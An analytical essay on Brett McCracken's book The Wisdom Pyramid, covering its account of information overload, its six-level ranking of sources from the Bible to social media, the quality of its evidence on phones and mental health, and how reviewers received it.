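# Brett McCracken's The Wisdom Pyramid as a framework for judging information technology

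## Where the book came from and what it says information overload does

*The Wisdom Pyramid* (2021) is a short popular book by Brett McCracken, an American evangelical writer, about how people should choose what they read, watch and hear. McCracken argues that the internet has given people more information than any earlier generation had and has left them less wise. He blames a bad "information diet," in which people take in too much, too fast, and choose it to suit themselves. His remedy, modeled on the old American food pyramid, ranks six sources by importance, from the Bible at the base to the internet and social media at the tip. He uses "wisdom" to mean rightly ordered love and reverence toward God, which guides a person's judgment, so someone could know many facts and have very little wisdom.

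McCracken is a senior editor and director of communications at The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation with a busy website. He has a master's degree in cinema and media studies from UCLA and, according to his Rotten Tomatoes page, has been a regular film critic for *Christianity Today*. When the book came out, he was also an elder of a church in Southern California. His job probably matters most to the book, because it put him in close contact with The Gospel Coalition's social media. He told his colleague Collin Hansen, in *The dangers of a diet based on digital junk food*, that he would probably not have written the book without that experience.

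### A conference slide and a borrowed chart

In 2017 McCracken spoke at Canvas, a conference in Portland, Oregon, on how a Christian can find joy in a "fake-news world". He sketched a pyramid of sources for a slide and asked a designer friend to make it look like the government's food chart. People in the audience photographed the slide and shared it on Instagram, and McCracken pointed out the irony of this to Benjamin Morris in *The Wisdom Pyramid, Part II*. In August 2017 he put the graphic on his own website, in a post also called *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2017), with a paragraph or two on each level. The book grew from there, and he told a conference audience in 2021 that he had finished the manuscript in December 2019. The printed introduction discusses the COVID-19 pandemic at some length, so he must have added those pages later.

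McCracken calls the food pyramid "a brilliant visual guide", though most nutritionists would now be more critical. The US Department of Agriculture published it in 1992, with grains at the base (six to eleven servings a day) and fats, oils and sugars at the tip, labelled "use sparingly". According to Abels (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the department was following the scientific view at the time that low-fat diets protected the heart. Later research found that refined grains and added sugar are also harmful, and that some fats are good for people. The department redrew the pyramid with vertical stripes in 2005, which people found confusing, and replaced it in 2011 with MyPlate, a picture of a divided dinner plate.

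In January 2026 HHS, the US health department, brought back the food pyramid upside down, saying that its new dietary guidelines "reclaim the food pyramid". Aubrey (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.’s new food pyramid puts meat, cheese and vegetables* that the new version has red meat, cheese, vegetables and fruit at the top. Whole grains are now at the narrow bottom, and critics at George Washington University object that this plays down their importance (*The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030*, 2026). Readers who first see a food pyramid in this form will be inclined to read McCracken's chart upside down.

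The reversal doesn't directly undermine McCracken's ranking, since he bases it on theology and takes only the shape from nutrition. He also knew that the base had changed, because he wrote in the 2017 post that carbohydrates "are (or used to be)" the foundation. It is more awkward for him that, as a dietitian told Abels, the food pyramid shaped public awareness but had a limited effect on what people ate. A chart of good reading could easily become popular in classrooms and still have little effect on what people do when they pick up a phone.

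### Three bad habits

McCracken gives the first half of the book to diagnosis. He starts with "post-truth", Oxford Dictionaries' word of the year for 2016, which describes a condition in which feeling and personal belief shape opinion more than facts do. He then cites two *Time* magazine covers published half a century apart, "Is God Dead?" and "Is Truth Dead?", and concludes that people who do away with God do away with truth. That is a theological premise that no survey could settle, though evidence can bear on his separate account of what people do with their phones.

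The first habit is eating too much, which McCracken calls information gluttony. A supermarket can stock only so many brands of coffee, but the internet has no such limit, so a tired parent who looks up how to get a baby to sleep finds many advisers who disagree. News channels with twenty-four hours to fill lower their standard for what counts as news, and websites that compete for clicks sharpen their headlines. McCracken supports this with some very large numbers, one of which is wrong. He cites an estimate of 463 exabytes of new data a day by 2025 and equates it with 212,765,957 DVDs. That is how many standard 4.7-gigabyte discs a single exabyte would fill. The full 463 exabytes would fill nearly a hundred billion, so the error understates his case. But such totals are a poor measure of anyone's diet, because nobody takes in more than a tiny fraction of the data and a day has the same number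 of hours however much there is.

The second habit is eating too fast, which McCracken covers in a chapter on "perpetual novelty". Readers who hurry from one item to the next have no time to consider whether a story is sound before sharing it. Reporters and public bodies also hurry and make mistakes. In a passage quoted in the blog post *perceptual presentism* (2023), McCracken complains about people who go "all in" for a cause for a few months and then drop it, which he thinks weakens the perseverance that hard problems require.

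Speed also leads to the third habit, eating only what tastes good to me. McCracken says that once people have caught newspapers and health agencies in enough errors, they fall back on trusting themselves, and technology companies make this comfortable by tailoring search results and feeds to each user. He objects that people are poor judges of what is good for them (he admits that the pizzas he designs himself usually disappoint him) and that people who each rely on their own set of facts have little in common to argue from. He doesn't ask for blind deference to experts, though, and told Morris that they have blind spots and that outsiders often add something useful.

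*Brett McCracken. The Wisdom Pyramid* (Sakač, 2023) reports that in the chapter on this habit, "'Look Within' Autonomy", McCracken argues that life online makes it easier to leave the physical body out of one's idea of the self. In an interview with the ERLC, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, he names this as one of the reasons transgender identity has become prominent in the internet age. He offers no data for the link in the interview, and the argument depends on his belief that God made the body and set its limits.

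### Five symptoms of gluttony

McCracken lists five symptoms of taking in too much information. The first is anxiety. He quotes the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin, who says that constantly switching between tasks burns through the brain's fuel and raises cortisol, a stress hormone. McCracken also blames the amount of bad news, from tornado warnings to school shootings, that arrives by notification. The second symptom is fragmentation. A feed puts an obituary beside a baby announcement and worship music beside a video of a snake chasing an iguana, and he thinks readers gradually lose their sense of what matters.

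He calls the third symptom impotence, and he relies on Neil Postman, the American media critic who wrote *Amusing Ourselves to Death* in the 1980s. Postman's "information-action ratio" describes how much of what people learn they can act on. Postman argued that before the telegraph, people valued information largely because they could do something with it. The telegraph brought them a flood of news from places they could not affect, so their knowledge grew much faster than their ability to act on it. McCracken's examples are political protests in Venezuela, a volcanic eruption in New Zealand and a snake in a toilet in Florida. A reader in Ohio, say, can do almost nothing about any of them. Social media lets the reader reply, but McCracken thinks replies mostly add noise.

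McCracken thinks information overload leads people to neglect whatever is nearby. He told Morris that some members of his own church were more animated by an obscure quarrel on Twitter than by people in the same congregation who needed practical help. This is the most persuasive part of his diagnosis because it identifies something specific that people neglect when their attention is elsewhere. The general principle, that information is bad when people can't act on it, is less convincing. McCracken told the ERLC that for most of history people had access only to information they could act on, but that can't be quite right, since people also heard old stories and travellers' tales. Genesis, too, describes distant events that its readers can't act on. If reading it is good for people, as McCracken certainly believes, then a poor information-action ratio isn't enough to make information bad.

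The last two symptoms concern choice. Faced with too many options, people freeze, as they do at a Netflix menu. McCracken calls this "overchoice", a word he borrows from Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), and he sees the same thing in Christians who try one church after another and commit to none. People also respond to excess with confirmation bias, saving effort by picking sources that already agree with them. Personalised feeds then do the picking for them. McCracken quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the result, which is that each person's view of the world is invisible to those who misunderstand them.

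McCracken closes the chapter with Genesis 3, in which Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit of the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. He reads the fall as a temptation to godlike knowledge and sees the same lure in the smartphone. He wonders, more or less jokingly, whether the bitten apple on the back of his iPhone is a nod to Eve. But his reading is serious, because it treats overload as a form of an old sin rather than a problem of time management. That sin is wanting to know everything, which he says "only leads to grief".

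### How good is the evidence of harm?

McCracken tells of asking forty college students whether they owned a smartphone, and all forty raised their hands. When he asked who would say the phone had made them a "better, happier, healthier person", three raised their hands. The story shows only that few people in one room would publicly credit their phones with all three improvements. A student whose phone had made no difference would also have kept a hand down.

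McCracken relies more on Jean Twenge, the psychologist whose book *iGen* (2017) describes the generation that grew up with smartphones. Twenge found that depression, loneliness and other problems among American teenagers began rising steeply in the years after the iPhone appeared in 2007. "Surely that is not a coincidence," McCracken writes. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect phones, but a population-wide trend cannot show that the teenagers who used phones most were the ones who became ill, and other changes in those years could also explain it. He also cites a Blue Cross Blue Shield report that diagnoses of major depression had risen 33 percent since 2013, but diagnoses can rise either because more people are ill or because doctors check for depression more often.

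The loneliness figures are McCracken's weakest evidence. He says that people are "increasingly lonely" and cites a 2018 survey of more than 20,000 American adults, 46 percent of whom said they sometimes or always felt alone. One survey from one year cannot show an increase. Worse for his argument, Cigna's *Loneliness Report* (2018), on the same survey, lists among its main findings that social media use alone does not predict loneliness. Very heavy users had an average loneliness score of 43.5 and people who never used social media 41.7, scores that Cigna called "not markedly different". Younger adults were both lonelier and heavier users, which may be why loneliness and social media use seem to go together. McCracken reports that the young are lonelier but leaves out the finding about social media.

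Newer research supports the correlation but leaves the cause much less certain. HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026) reports a review of 153 studies in which Samantha Teague and colleagues linked young people's social media use to depression, self-injurious thoughts and other problems, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.21. Squaring those figures shows that roughly 1 to 4 percent of the variation between young people goes along with social media use. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* also found a small, consistent correlation, but its reviewers rated only one of the seven reviews they drew on as high quality. Social media might harm mental health, unhappy teenagers might turn to social media, or something else, such as poverty or parenting, might drive both. The UK reviewers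 found some evidence that heavier use comes before a decline, but that order doesn't prove that the use caused the decline. They found no reviews on time spent with smartphones themselves, which is the subject of Twenge's curve.

Some researchers think the causal case is now strong. One chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) draws on experiments as well as surveys and concludes that social media harms young people on the scale of whole populations. In the next chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out that professional scientific bodies have come to different conclusions. McCracken may turn out to be right about phones and teenagers, but what he offered in 2021 did not establish it. Even a firm result would cover only part of his claim. These studies mostly measure social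 media use and young people's mental health, whereas he is writing about people of every age and information in general, and by his definition someone in good mental health could still lack wisdom.

### Why he does not tell Christians to log off

McCracken knows that some Christians respond to these problems by proposing to unplug and form separate communities, as monks did in the early Middle Ages. He admits the appeal, and sometimes dreams of a retreat in the desert or the mountains, "full of books and free of phones".

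McCracken rejects the idea of leaving the internet by taking his own metaphor of sickness literally. Christians in the Roman empire nursed their pagan neighbours through plagues, and in 2014 the medical missionaries Kent Brantly and Nancy Writebol caught Ebola while caring for patients in West Africa. He argues that if the internet is full of sick people, Christians belong there, at some risk to themselves, and leaving would abandon others to something worse. This argument rests on missionary duty, so it gives readers without that duty little reason to stay, and they might well take the first half of the book as grounds for throwing their phones away.

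McCracken also has more worldly reasons for not rejecting the internet. He told Hansen that he is "not a total Luddite", that the internet does some good, and that keeping every device away from children is probably unrealistic. In his 2021 talk, he cheerfully conceded that he earns his living online as an editor. But he told the ERLC that Christians should be "visitors but not permanent residents online", because he believes the people who post the vilest things are often the ones who never leave.

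## The six sources of wisdom and why they are ranked

If Christians should only visit the internet, they have to get their wisdom elsewhere. In the second half of the book, McCracken gives a chapter to each of six sources: the Bible, the church, nature, books, beauty, and the internet and social media together. He doesn't prescribe how much time to spend on each. In Crossway's *Inherent Dangers of the Information Age*, a podcast from his publisher, he says he doesn't expect anyone to spend most of an ordinary day reading the Bible, and that a holiday in a national park will naturally include more nature than other weeks. He wants readers to ask which source they measure the others by, and where they go when they want approval or entertainment.

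Officially, therefore, the width of a layer represents authority, not time. *What Is the Wisdom Pyramid?*, from McCracken's publisher Crossway, blurs this distinction by describing wisdom as spending more time turning the pages of Bibles than scrolling through feeds. McCracken blurred it too in 2017, when he complained that social media was the base of many people's pyramids because they spent most of their time there. The two measures can give different results, since a nurse who reads one psalm before a twelve-hour shift in front of a screen might do well on authority and badly on time.

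### The Bible and the church

McCracken puts the Bible at the base because he believes God speaks directly in it, which theologians call special revelation. Denison Forum's *What is the "Wisdom Pyramid"?* (2021) quotes him calling it "the only infallible source of truth". According to Sakač, McCracken advises readers to apply the Bible to all of life, let it set the terms in which they think, value the whole and not just favourite parts, and accept that some of it will stay obscure. The reading should end in worship and obedience. McCracken admits that the Bible is the broccoli of the diet, and that he, like most people, usually reads emails and tweets in the morning before any Scripture.

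The church comes next because McCracken believes God is present among his people. The church here includes both the local congregation and two thousand years of Christian teaching. He told Hansen that a church is an "interpretive community", whose members help one another understand the Bible and notice one another's blind spots. In his 2021 talk he also stressed physical presence, such as taking communion between an eighty-year-old and a sixteen-year-old. He was glad of online services during the pandemic but thought them nowhere near the ideal. He recommends attending in person and staying in one congregation long enough for people to know you.

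### Nature, books and beauty

Nature is third because God made it. Christians call what people can learn of God this way general revelation, and McCracken compares it to learning about Van Gogh by looking at enough of his paintings. It supplements Scripture but never replaces it. He also likes nature because nobody can argue with it, since rain falls on Democrats and Republicans alike. He advises readers to go outside, get their hands in the dirt, and pay attention. The rain example works for the weather, which anyone can check, but less well for what he most wants people to learn from nature. McCracken describes sitting on a beach and finding a picture of eternity in the endless waves, but someone without his beliefs could watch the same waves and not think of eternity at all.

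McCracken values books partly for what they contain and partly for what reading does to the reader. He told the ERLC that spending several days with one author, listening without answering back, is practice for the biblical command to be "quick to listen, slow to speak". Reading also teaches people to keep what is useful in an argument and drop the rest, a skill he thinks they are losing. Sakač reports three rules for choosing books: to read old ones, at C. S. Lewis's rate of one for every three new ones, to read ones that challenge your view of the world, and to read what you enjoy. McCracken draws on the critic Alan Jacobs for the last rule, according to Christianity Today's *After Binging on the Internet in 2020, We Need a Major Knowledge-Diet*.

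McCracken doesn't always find the first two rules easy to follow. When the ERLC asked for recommendations, he named five books that had shaped him, by Lewis, Marilynne Robinson, J. I. Packer, Neil Postman and John Stott. All five were published after 1940, and of the authors only Postman wasn't a Christian. But McCracken told Hansen that he was trying to take his own advice and had just read Pascal's *Pensées* and underlined almost every line.

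Beauty covers film, music and the other arts. McCracken, who works as an arts editor, argues that the Bible itself supports this layer, since God chose to reveal himself through stories, poems and parables rather than a list of bullet points. Beauty makes truth easier to remember, which is why Sunday schools teach with songs. It also has no immediate use, so it gets busy people to stop. He told Morris that his strongest encounters with art had all come when he was still, silent and undistracted, and he recommends approaching art that way. He told Crossway that beauty includes novels, which blurs the boundary with the layer below. *Gilead*, the Robinson novel on his list, could belong to either the fourth layer or the fifth.

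### The internet and social media

McCracken compares social media to candy, which its makers have designed to keep people coming back. He still includes the internet in the pyramid because it gives access to a great deal of knowledge and gives a platform to people who had none. Sakač summarises his rules: go online with a purpose, look for quality, slow down, read things that challenge you, and share what is good. McCracken adds that people should leave once they have done what they came to do. He worries most about people who have five minutes to spare and start scrolling for no reason, because the algorithm then determines what they see next.

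McCracken also thinks the internet is at its best when it points people to the other layers, as when someone shares an album or an article about a river. This makes it an odd member of the list, because the Bible and the natural world are things to learn from, whereas the internet is mostly a way of delivering things, including Bibles and recordings of sermons. A person reading Augustine on a phone is arguably using the fourth and sixth layers at once. His advice about purpose and pace is easier to apply to this case than his ranking is.

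### What changed after 2017

The first version of the chart also had six layers, but McCracken divided them differently.

| Layer, from the base up | 2017 post | 2021 book |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bible | Bible |
| Second | Church | Church |
| Third | Nature and beauty | Nature |
| Fourth | Books | Books |
| Fifth | Internet | Beauty |
| Sixth | Social media | Internet and social media |

Beauty fell the most, from sharing a layer with nature and ranking ahead of books in 2017 to ranking behind books by 2021. The internet also moved down. In 2017 McCracken wrote that it did not belong in the "dreaded" fats-and-oils position, since it was a fact of life and had plenty of good in it, and he applied the label "use sparingly" only to social media. He later told Crossway that he had deliberately put both the internet and social media where the fats, oils and sweets used to be. Merging them loses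 a useful distinction, because looking up a train time is not much like scrolling through Instagram.

### Three reasons that don't quite match

In *Explaining the Order of the Wisdom Pyramid's Levels*, McCracken gives two reasons for the order. One is closeness to God. If God is the source of wisdom, then people should look first to his words, then to his people, then to what he made. This reason orders only the bottom three layers. People make books, films and websites alike, so closeness to God doesn't determine how to rank them.

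The other reason for the ranking is time. McCracken thinks that what has lasted is generally more nourishing, so the layers run from the eternal Word to soon-forgotten social media posts. This explains the top of the pyramid well but fits the lower layers less well. Nature is much older than the church, so on age alone the two should swap places. McCracken's answer in 2017 was that the church "will outlive the universe", a belief that only Christians are likely to share. Age would also put beauty above books, since people sang and painted long before anyone wrote a book.

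A third reason for the ranking comes from McCracken's view of the Bible as the standard for judging everything else. That alone explains why the Bible is the base, but not how the other five layers are ordered. He extends the reason by asking how easily each source misleads people who have lost hold of the standard. In his talk, McCracken said that beauty is not the second least important source, "just the second most prone to being an avenue of foolishness". He told Crossway that artists are often tempted to dwell on ambiguity until nothing seems certain. That may be true, but books aren't obviously safer. Plenty of people have gone badly wrong because of a book, and McCracken encourages Christians to read hostile ones.

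All three reasons support putting the Bible at the bottom, and none would move social media from the top. McCracken cares most about those two placements. He is less committed to the order in the middle. He says he could be persuaded to swap books and beauty, and he told Crossway that some positions are "a little arbitrary". The old version seems at least as good on this point, since only the argument about risk supports the change.

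### Scripture as the "interpretive grid"

In the pyramid, the Bible is both a source of wisdom and the test for every other source, which McCracken calls an "interpretive grid". A Christian who is uneasy about part of a beautiful film, for example, can ask what Scripture teaches on the subject, keep whatever agrees with it, and let the rest go. McCracken regards this as a kind of freedom. Someone with a fixed standard can read an atheist's book without fear, because she doesn't have to accept or reject it whole.

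Sakač reports a related claim that the Bible and the church are irreplaceable, while the other layers are indicators of truth that help people toward better knowledge. On this view, a person who never watched films at the cinema could still become wise, but great films could not make up for lacking the Bible. The church is considered irreplaceable even though its members make mistakes, probably because McCracken thinks people need it to read the Bible well.

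That creates a circle, because a Christian needs the Bible to judge what her church teaches and needs a church to understand the Bible. McCracken is aware of the danger, and complained to Hansen about people who pick verses to suit their politics. His remedy is a healthy, diverse congregation that also learns from earlier centuries. This probably catches many careless readings, but denominations have studied the same text for hundreds of years and still disagree about whether to baptise babies.

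McCracken goes further by claiming that people without an infallible source can never ultimately determine whether anything is true or false. This is too strong, because doctors, historians and mechanics catch many errors by checking fallible evidence against other fallible evidence. His own example of rain is a counterexample, since nobody needs an infallible text to find out whether it is raining. He may mean only that such people lack a final standard for moral questions, which is a more serious, philosophical claim.

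### The other wisdom pyramid

Information science has a different pyramid, with data at the base, then information, knowledge, and wisdom at the top. Its layers are stages of processing. For example, a parent's notes of when a baby woke are data. The summary that the baby woke four times a night this week is information, understanding why babies of that age wake is knowledge, and deciding sensibly what to do is wisdom.

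McCracken's layers are sources, and any of them could supply material for any stage in the information scientists' pyramid. He hopes the whole diet will produce wisdom, so wisdom isn't itself a layer. The tip is the riskiest part of his pyramid but the best part of theirs. Both pyramids trace back loosely to T. S. Eliot's lines asking where wisdom has been lost in knowledge and knowledge in information. McCracken opens his first chapter with those lines, and information scientists also like to quote them.

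In an extract reprinted on the blog page *Wisdom Is Liberation* (2023), McCracken calls wisdom a moral orientation that God gives to those who ask. He writes that it is not "mere data processing" and that "there's no algorithm for it", so he would object to treating it as simply the last stage of refining information. He also compares wisdom to a healthy kidney, which keeps nutrients and filters out waste. On his account, a person therefore needs some wisdom before taking in information.

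### A baby who won't sleep

McCracken spends only a few sentences on a tired parent who wants advice on sleep training, asking "Whose method actually works?" before moving on to coffee and Thanksgiving recipes. He never applies his six layers to the example, but it is a good one to try because the parent has a real question and needs an answer tonight.

Suppose a mother has read six articles, and half of them recommend letting her baby cry for a while and the other half call that cruel. McCracken's rules for the internet are useful here. She should go online with that one question, choose a source with good reason to know, such as a paediatric association, and stop when she has something sensible to try, since a seventh article is unlikely to help. Because McCracken ranks the church above the internet, she should also ask parents in her church, who know her, can see the baby, and might bring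 dinner. If she reads parenting forums every night, she will pick up other parents' anxieties and feuds along with their tips. McCracken would much rather she learned what a good mother is from Scripture and her congregation.

She still can't tell from any of this whether leaving a baby to cry does any harm. The Bible doesn't discuss sleep training, so she can't test the medical claim against it. Older friends may be confidently wrong. In the 1990s American doctors began a campaign to get parents to lay babies on their backs, because babies who slept on their stomachs were more likely to die suddenly. A grandmother at church who raised her children in the 1970s may well have learned the opposite, and the mother would find the right advice fastest on a public health website, which is in the layer McCracken trusts least. He could fairly reply, as he told Morris, that wise people listen to experts.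 But that rule comes from his account of humility, and readers couldn't work it out from the order of the layers.

### Discernment, patience and humility

McCracken's last chapter describes a wise person and matches one mark of wisdom to each of the three bad habits. In the extracts in *Wisdom Is Liberation*, discernment, his answer to too much information, means approaching it with a plan. Patience, his answer to a world that moves too fast, means taking in longer and deeper pieces and making time to think them over. Humility, his answer to putting oneself at the centre, means seeking guidance and distrusting one's own instincts.

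Anyone could adopt the first two marks without sharing McCracken's religion, and the sleepless parent would do well to. Humility is more complicated because McCracken's humble person is not too sure of her own grasp of truth but is sure that God reveals it. He quotes Packer to say that faith comes before understanding. A sceptic would say that this exempts the most important belief from the caution he recommends everywhere else, but McCracken would reply that humility means trusting God over one's own judgment.

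When Hansen asked McCracken to name a wise person, he chose his father, to whom he dedicated the book. McCracken remembers that his father had a huge Bible marked in several colours of highlighter, was always active in church, and took the family camping in national parks. At the time of the conversation, his father was in his seventies and still read constantly because he wanted to learn more.

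## How readers and reviewers judged the book

Almost everyone who reviewed *The Wisdom Pyramid* already agreed with McCracken that wisdom comes from God, so they judged his advice more than his premises. John Dyer, a theology professor at Dallas Theological Seminary who has written his own book about technology, reviewed it for Christianity Today. George P. Wood wrote for a magazine of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, and Benjamin Morris wrote for a Presbyterian magazine. Mark Redfern, a Baptist pastor in Kentucky, also reviewed the book, as did Matej Sakač in an evangelical theology journal.

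The main exception is Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine, which ran a one-paragraph review in December 2020, two months before publication. Secular newspapers and Catholic magazines appear to have ignored the book, and nobody seems to have published a hostile review. Reviewers therefore largely didn't challenge the claims an outsider would most want to dispute, including the claim that people without an infallible source can never ultimately tell true from false.

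The reviewers didn't check McCracken's evidence of harm either. Denison Forum's reviewer took one of his premises further, writing that doing away with God and truth can lead to anarchy, as it did at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. That is a poor example, because some of the people who broke in prayed aloud in the Senate chamber.

### An award from his own employer

The book won the Christian Living category in The Gospel Coalition's *TGC Book Awards 2021* (2021). McCracken judged the arts category that year, and one of the four judges who chose his book was Megan Hill, an editor at the organisation whose endorsement also appears on his website. Winners should be "gospel-centered" and faithful to Scripture, according to Rush to Press' *Crossway celebrates two TGC Book Award winners in 2021* (2021). The prize shows that McCracken's colleagues admired the book, but it isn't independent evidence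 of its quality. However, the judges gave only an honourable mention to Tim Keller, an even more prominent insider who had co-founded the organisation.

The cover endorsements are advertising, but in one of them Mark Vroegop, then a pastor in Indianapolis, wrote that he used the diagram in church the Sunday after he first saw it. He has since become president of The Gospel Coalition, according to Crossway's page for the book.

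Other evidence of use is just as anecdotal, and there seem to be no public figures for sales or translations. *Wisdom for the Information Age* (Wood, 2021) recommended the book for small groups and Sunday school, partly because each chapter ends with discussion questions. Evelyn Pedersen (2022), reviewing it for the Canadian magazine *Faith Today*, suggested it for first-year courses at Christian colleges. One reader commented on Detroit Baptist Theological Seminary's website that he had taught the book in two lessons and was planning another lesson on each level. He had started with the Bible and paused there to give "a dozen or so" lessons on how to interpret it.

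### What reviewers liked

Reviewers liked the image of the pyramid. Morris had spent several years looking for a metaphor for wisdom and felt that McCracken had brought him closer to one. He thinks the central paradox of wisdom is that people who gain more of it become more aware of how little they have.

But reviewers didn't all read the picture the same way. Dyer understood that the pyramid doesn't tell anyone how many minutes to spend on each source. The reviewer at the evangelical blog Ethics and Culture took it to mean that the Bible should make up the largest share of a person's information. Pedersen saw three levels where McCracken has six, and grouped nature, books and beauty as "non-essential". McCracken is partly to blame for this, since he has sometimes blurred the distinction between a source's authority and the time to spend on it.

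Reviewers also liked the practical advice. The reviewer for Detroit Baptist Theological Seminary adopted three habits from the book: never going online without a purpose, sometimes driving without a podcast so that he could think, and saving his emotional energy for local issues where he might make a difference. The book led Redfern (2021), in *Book Review*, to suggest reading five old books for every new one. The ratio McCracken takes from C. S. Lewis is one old book for every three new ones.

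Several reviewers were relieved that McCracken doesn't tell people to abandon the internet. Morris called him "hardly a Luddite", and The Paradox Church's *Book Review* praised him for not recommending an "anti-technology monastery". Sakač also liked the tone, which he found neither fundamentalist nor divisive, and noted that McCracken quotes secular and Roman Catholic writers as well as evangelical ones. McCracken told Morris in an interview that he didn't want a book that was "90% railing on technology and the Internet".

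### The man who wanted less Micah

Dyer made the most serious objection, that what people read online changes how they read the Bible. A pastor in the Dallas area told him about a congregant who had complained about a series of sermons on Micah, a Hebrew prophet who calls for justice and mercy. The man wanted "more Paul and less prophets". Dyer suspects that Micah sounded too much like views the man had learned online to disapprove of. The man would probably have put the Bible and the church at the base of his own pyramid, as McCracken recommends, but what he read online apparently still affected how he heard Micah.

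Dyer presents this as something to consider in addition to the pyramid, but I think it goes deeper.

McCracken wants Christians to judge everything else by Scripture, but they can't do that well if their online reading has already shaped which parts of Scripture they will listen to.

McCracken accepts the facts behind the objection. In DashHouse's *The Wisdom Pyramid with Brett McCracken*, he says that even the average faithful churchgoer is "being discipled more by their online habits and echo chambers". In *27. Wisdom for pastors when digital is dominant (with Brett McCracken)*, a podcast from the church software company Subsplash, he said a churchgoer might get two or three hours of church a week and spend more than sixty looking at screens, so "it's just a numbers game". He gave no source for the sixty hours, and an office worker would spend many of them on email and spreadsheets. The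 remark is also awkward for his own chart, which deliberately gives no advice about hours, although readers would need it if hours are what shape people.

Carolyn Farny, one of the Subsplash hosts, made a similar point to Dyer's when she said that the internet had "bled into" the pyramid's other layers. McCracken replied, as he usually does, that the internet is best used to send people to those layers. That advice might help the man in Dallas spend his evenings differently, but it wouldn't show him that his reading of the Bible had changed.

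McCracken gave a better answer on Think Biblically, a podcast from Biola University, where he used to work. He said that people who read the Bible alone tend to read it through the lenses they already have, and that a fairly diverse congregation can correct them. The man was also breaking the book's rule about valuing the whole of Scripture. But his pastor was already offering that correction by preaching on Micah, and the man complained. McCracken's remedy is reasonable for the problem Dyer describes, but it only works on people who will stay and listen to a church that annoys them. Farny's co-host Nick Bogardus, who was a pastor during the pandemic, described emails from people threatening to leave over what their church said, or didn't say, about masks and vaccines.

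### Friends outside the church

Dyer also objects that the pyramid leaves out relationships with people outside the church, or at least outside one's own church. He thinks these people can bring new insight and even a fresh understanding of Scripture.

McCracken told Think Biblically that Christians should read books by atheists and others they disagree with, because an educated person can consider an argument without accepting it. But reading a book by an atheist is different from having an atheist friend. McCracken likes books partly because the reader can't interrupt the author, but this one-way communication also means the author can't notice that the reader has misunderstood or ask about her family.

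McCracken also cares about neighbours. He told Subsplash that he asks politically passionate young people in his church whom they will support for city council, and that many of them can't name a single local politician. But in his examples Christians help their neighbours, whereas Dyer wants Christians to learn from them too. McCracken perhaps comes closest to this in his remark to Hansen that contemplating a baby can bring wisdom because the baby is part of God's creation. That would put other people in the nature layer, which is an odd place for a colleague or a friend from another religion. Dyer is right about this gap, although McCracken could fill it without giving up anything else in the book.

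### Church during a pandemic

The Publishers Weekly reviewer noted that much of McCracken's advice involves being physically present, and called his failure to discuss the difficulty of meeting during social distancing "glaring". The timing explains much of the omission but doesn't fully excuse it, since McCracken went back to the finished manuscript to add material on COVID-19.

Hansen raised the problem with McCracken by describing a conversation with his 91-year-old grandmother. She began by saying how much she had missed her church friends, but by the end she said she would find it hard to go back, because she had been watching a pastor in another city and liked him so much. McCracken admitted that the situation was "a tricky thing". He said that church might be harder than usual to keep as a foundation for a while, and that Christians would then have to choose church again. He argued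 that they should, even though their local pastor was never going to preach as well as Tim Keller, because a church is a community and not just a source of sermons.

This is a good answer to the grandmother's second thoughts, but it gave people little help while churches were closed. That objection matters less now that they have reopened. By 2022 Pedersen counted the same chapter as a strength, because two years of online services had weakened attendance and McCracken argued "convincingly" for returning in person. McCracken still offers little to people who can never attend, such as those too ill to leave the house.

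### "So basic, that it is novel"

Publishers Weekly also called the book "rudimentary", though the reviewer thought its "simple rubric" would help Christians struggling with media overload. McCracken more or less agreed. He told Morris that the book "is so not novel, is so basic, that it is novel", and that he only hoped to present old answers in a way that would shake people out of their habits.

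That is a fair defence against the charge of being unoriginal. People often need reminding of things they know, and it would be odd for a book that recommends sources because they are old to claim originality. The defence is less convincing as an account of how the book will change anyone. McCracken told Think Biblically that young people most commonly respond by admitting he is right, then saying they are going to pull out their phones and start scrolling anyway. Teenagers who saw the diagram also agreed that their generation had turned it upside down. They already accept the basic point but lack a way to act on it, and another reminder may not give them one.

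### Is the pyramid out of date?

Sakač's main criticism is that the pyramid is "a borrowed and old concept" and no longer very popular, though he suggests that McCracken may have used it simply to organise the chapters.

Some reviewers misremember the food pyramid, which supports Sakač's complaint. Dyer puts fruit and vegetables at the base, where the 1992 version had grains, and Redfern describes a pyramid divided into "quadrants", which sounds more like the dinner plate that replaced it. As a complaint about style, though, it is minor. Both reviewers followed McCracken's argument easily, and it would have been strange to leave out the picture, since it is the part of the book that people photographed, downloaded and used in church.

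### Which half is better?

McCracken wanted the second half of the book to matter more. He told Morris that he would love his sons to be drawn to the better sources more than convinced by his account of the problem. The Detroit Baptist Theological Seminary reviewer, however, thought the shorter diagnosis had more substance, and everyone in his reading group agreed that the chapters on the six sources were well written but lacked the "incisive punch" of the diagnosis.

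The blogger markelacy (2021), in *Pyramids and Good Nutrition*, disagreed, complaining that he had to "slog through fifty pages" on a problem he already understood. He wanted McCracken to begin by describing a wise life. The two critics prefer different halves of the book, but both suggest that the positive case needed more work. McCracken's hopes for his sons show that he had the right aim, but they don't answer the criticism. His diagnosis is probably more gripping because it describes familiar habits, such as checking a phone while having coffee with a friend. The seminary reviewer's preference for the diagnosis is still a little worrying, because McCracken relies on weak statistics there.

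### Complaints he has heard in person

Morris asked McCracken how he could recommend all this without judging people who don't think their habits are bad. McCracken said that people must recognise the sickness to some extent before they will want a cure, and that he hopes everyone will eventually notice some symptom, such as getting angrier than they should about silly things on Twitter. He added that he was not presenting himself as "the pinnacle of wisdom". His answer is suitably modest, but it assumes that everyone who uses the internet heavily will end up feeling ill. He can tell people who spend hours online and feel fine only that they may still be unwise.

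People also ask him why he criticises the internet when he works for a website. He gave Subsplash much the same reason he gives other Christians for staying online, and said he regularly publishes articles telling readers to put down their phones and go outside. When a Think Biblically host encouraged listeners to visit The Gospel Coalition's site, McCracken suggested it could be a cookie in the dessert category.

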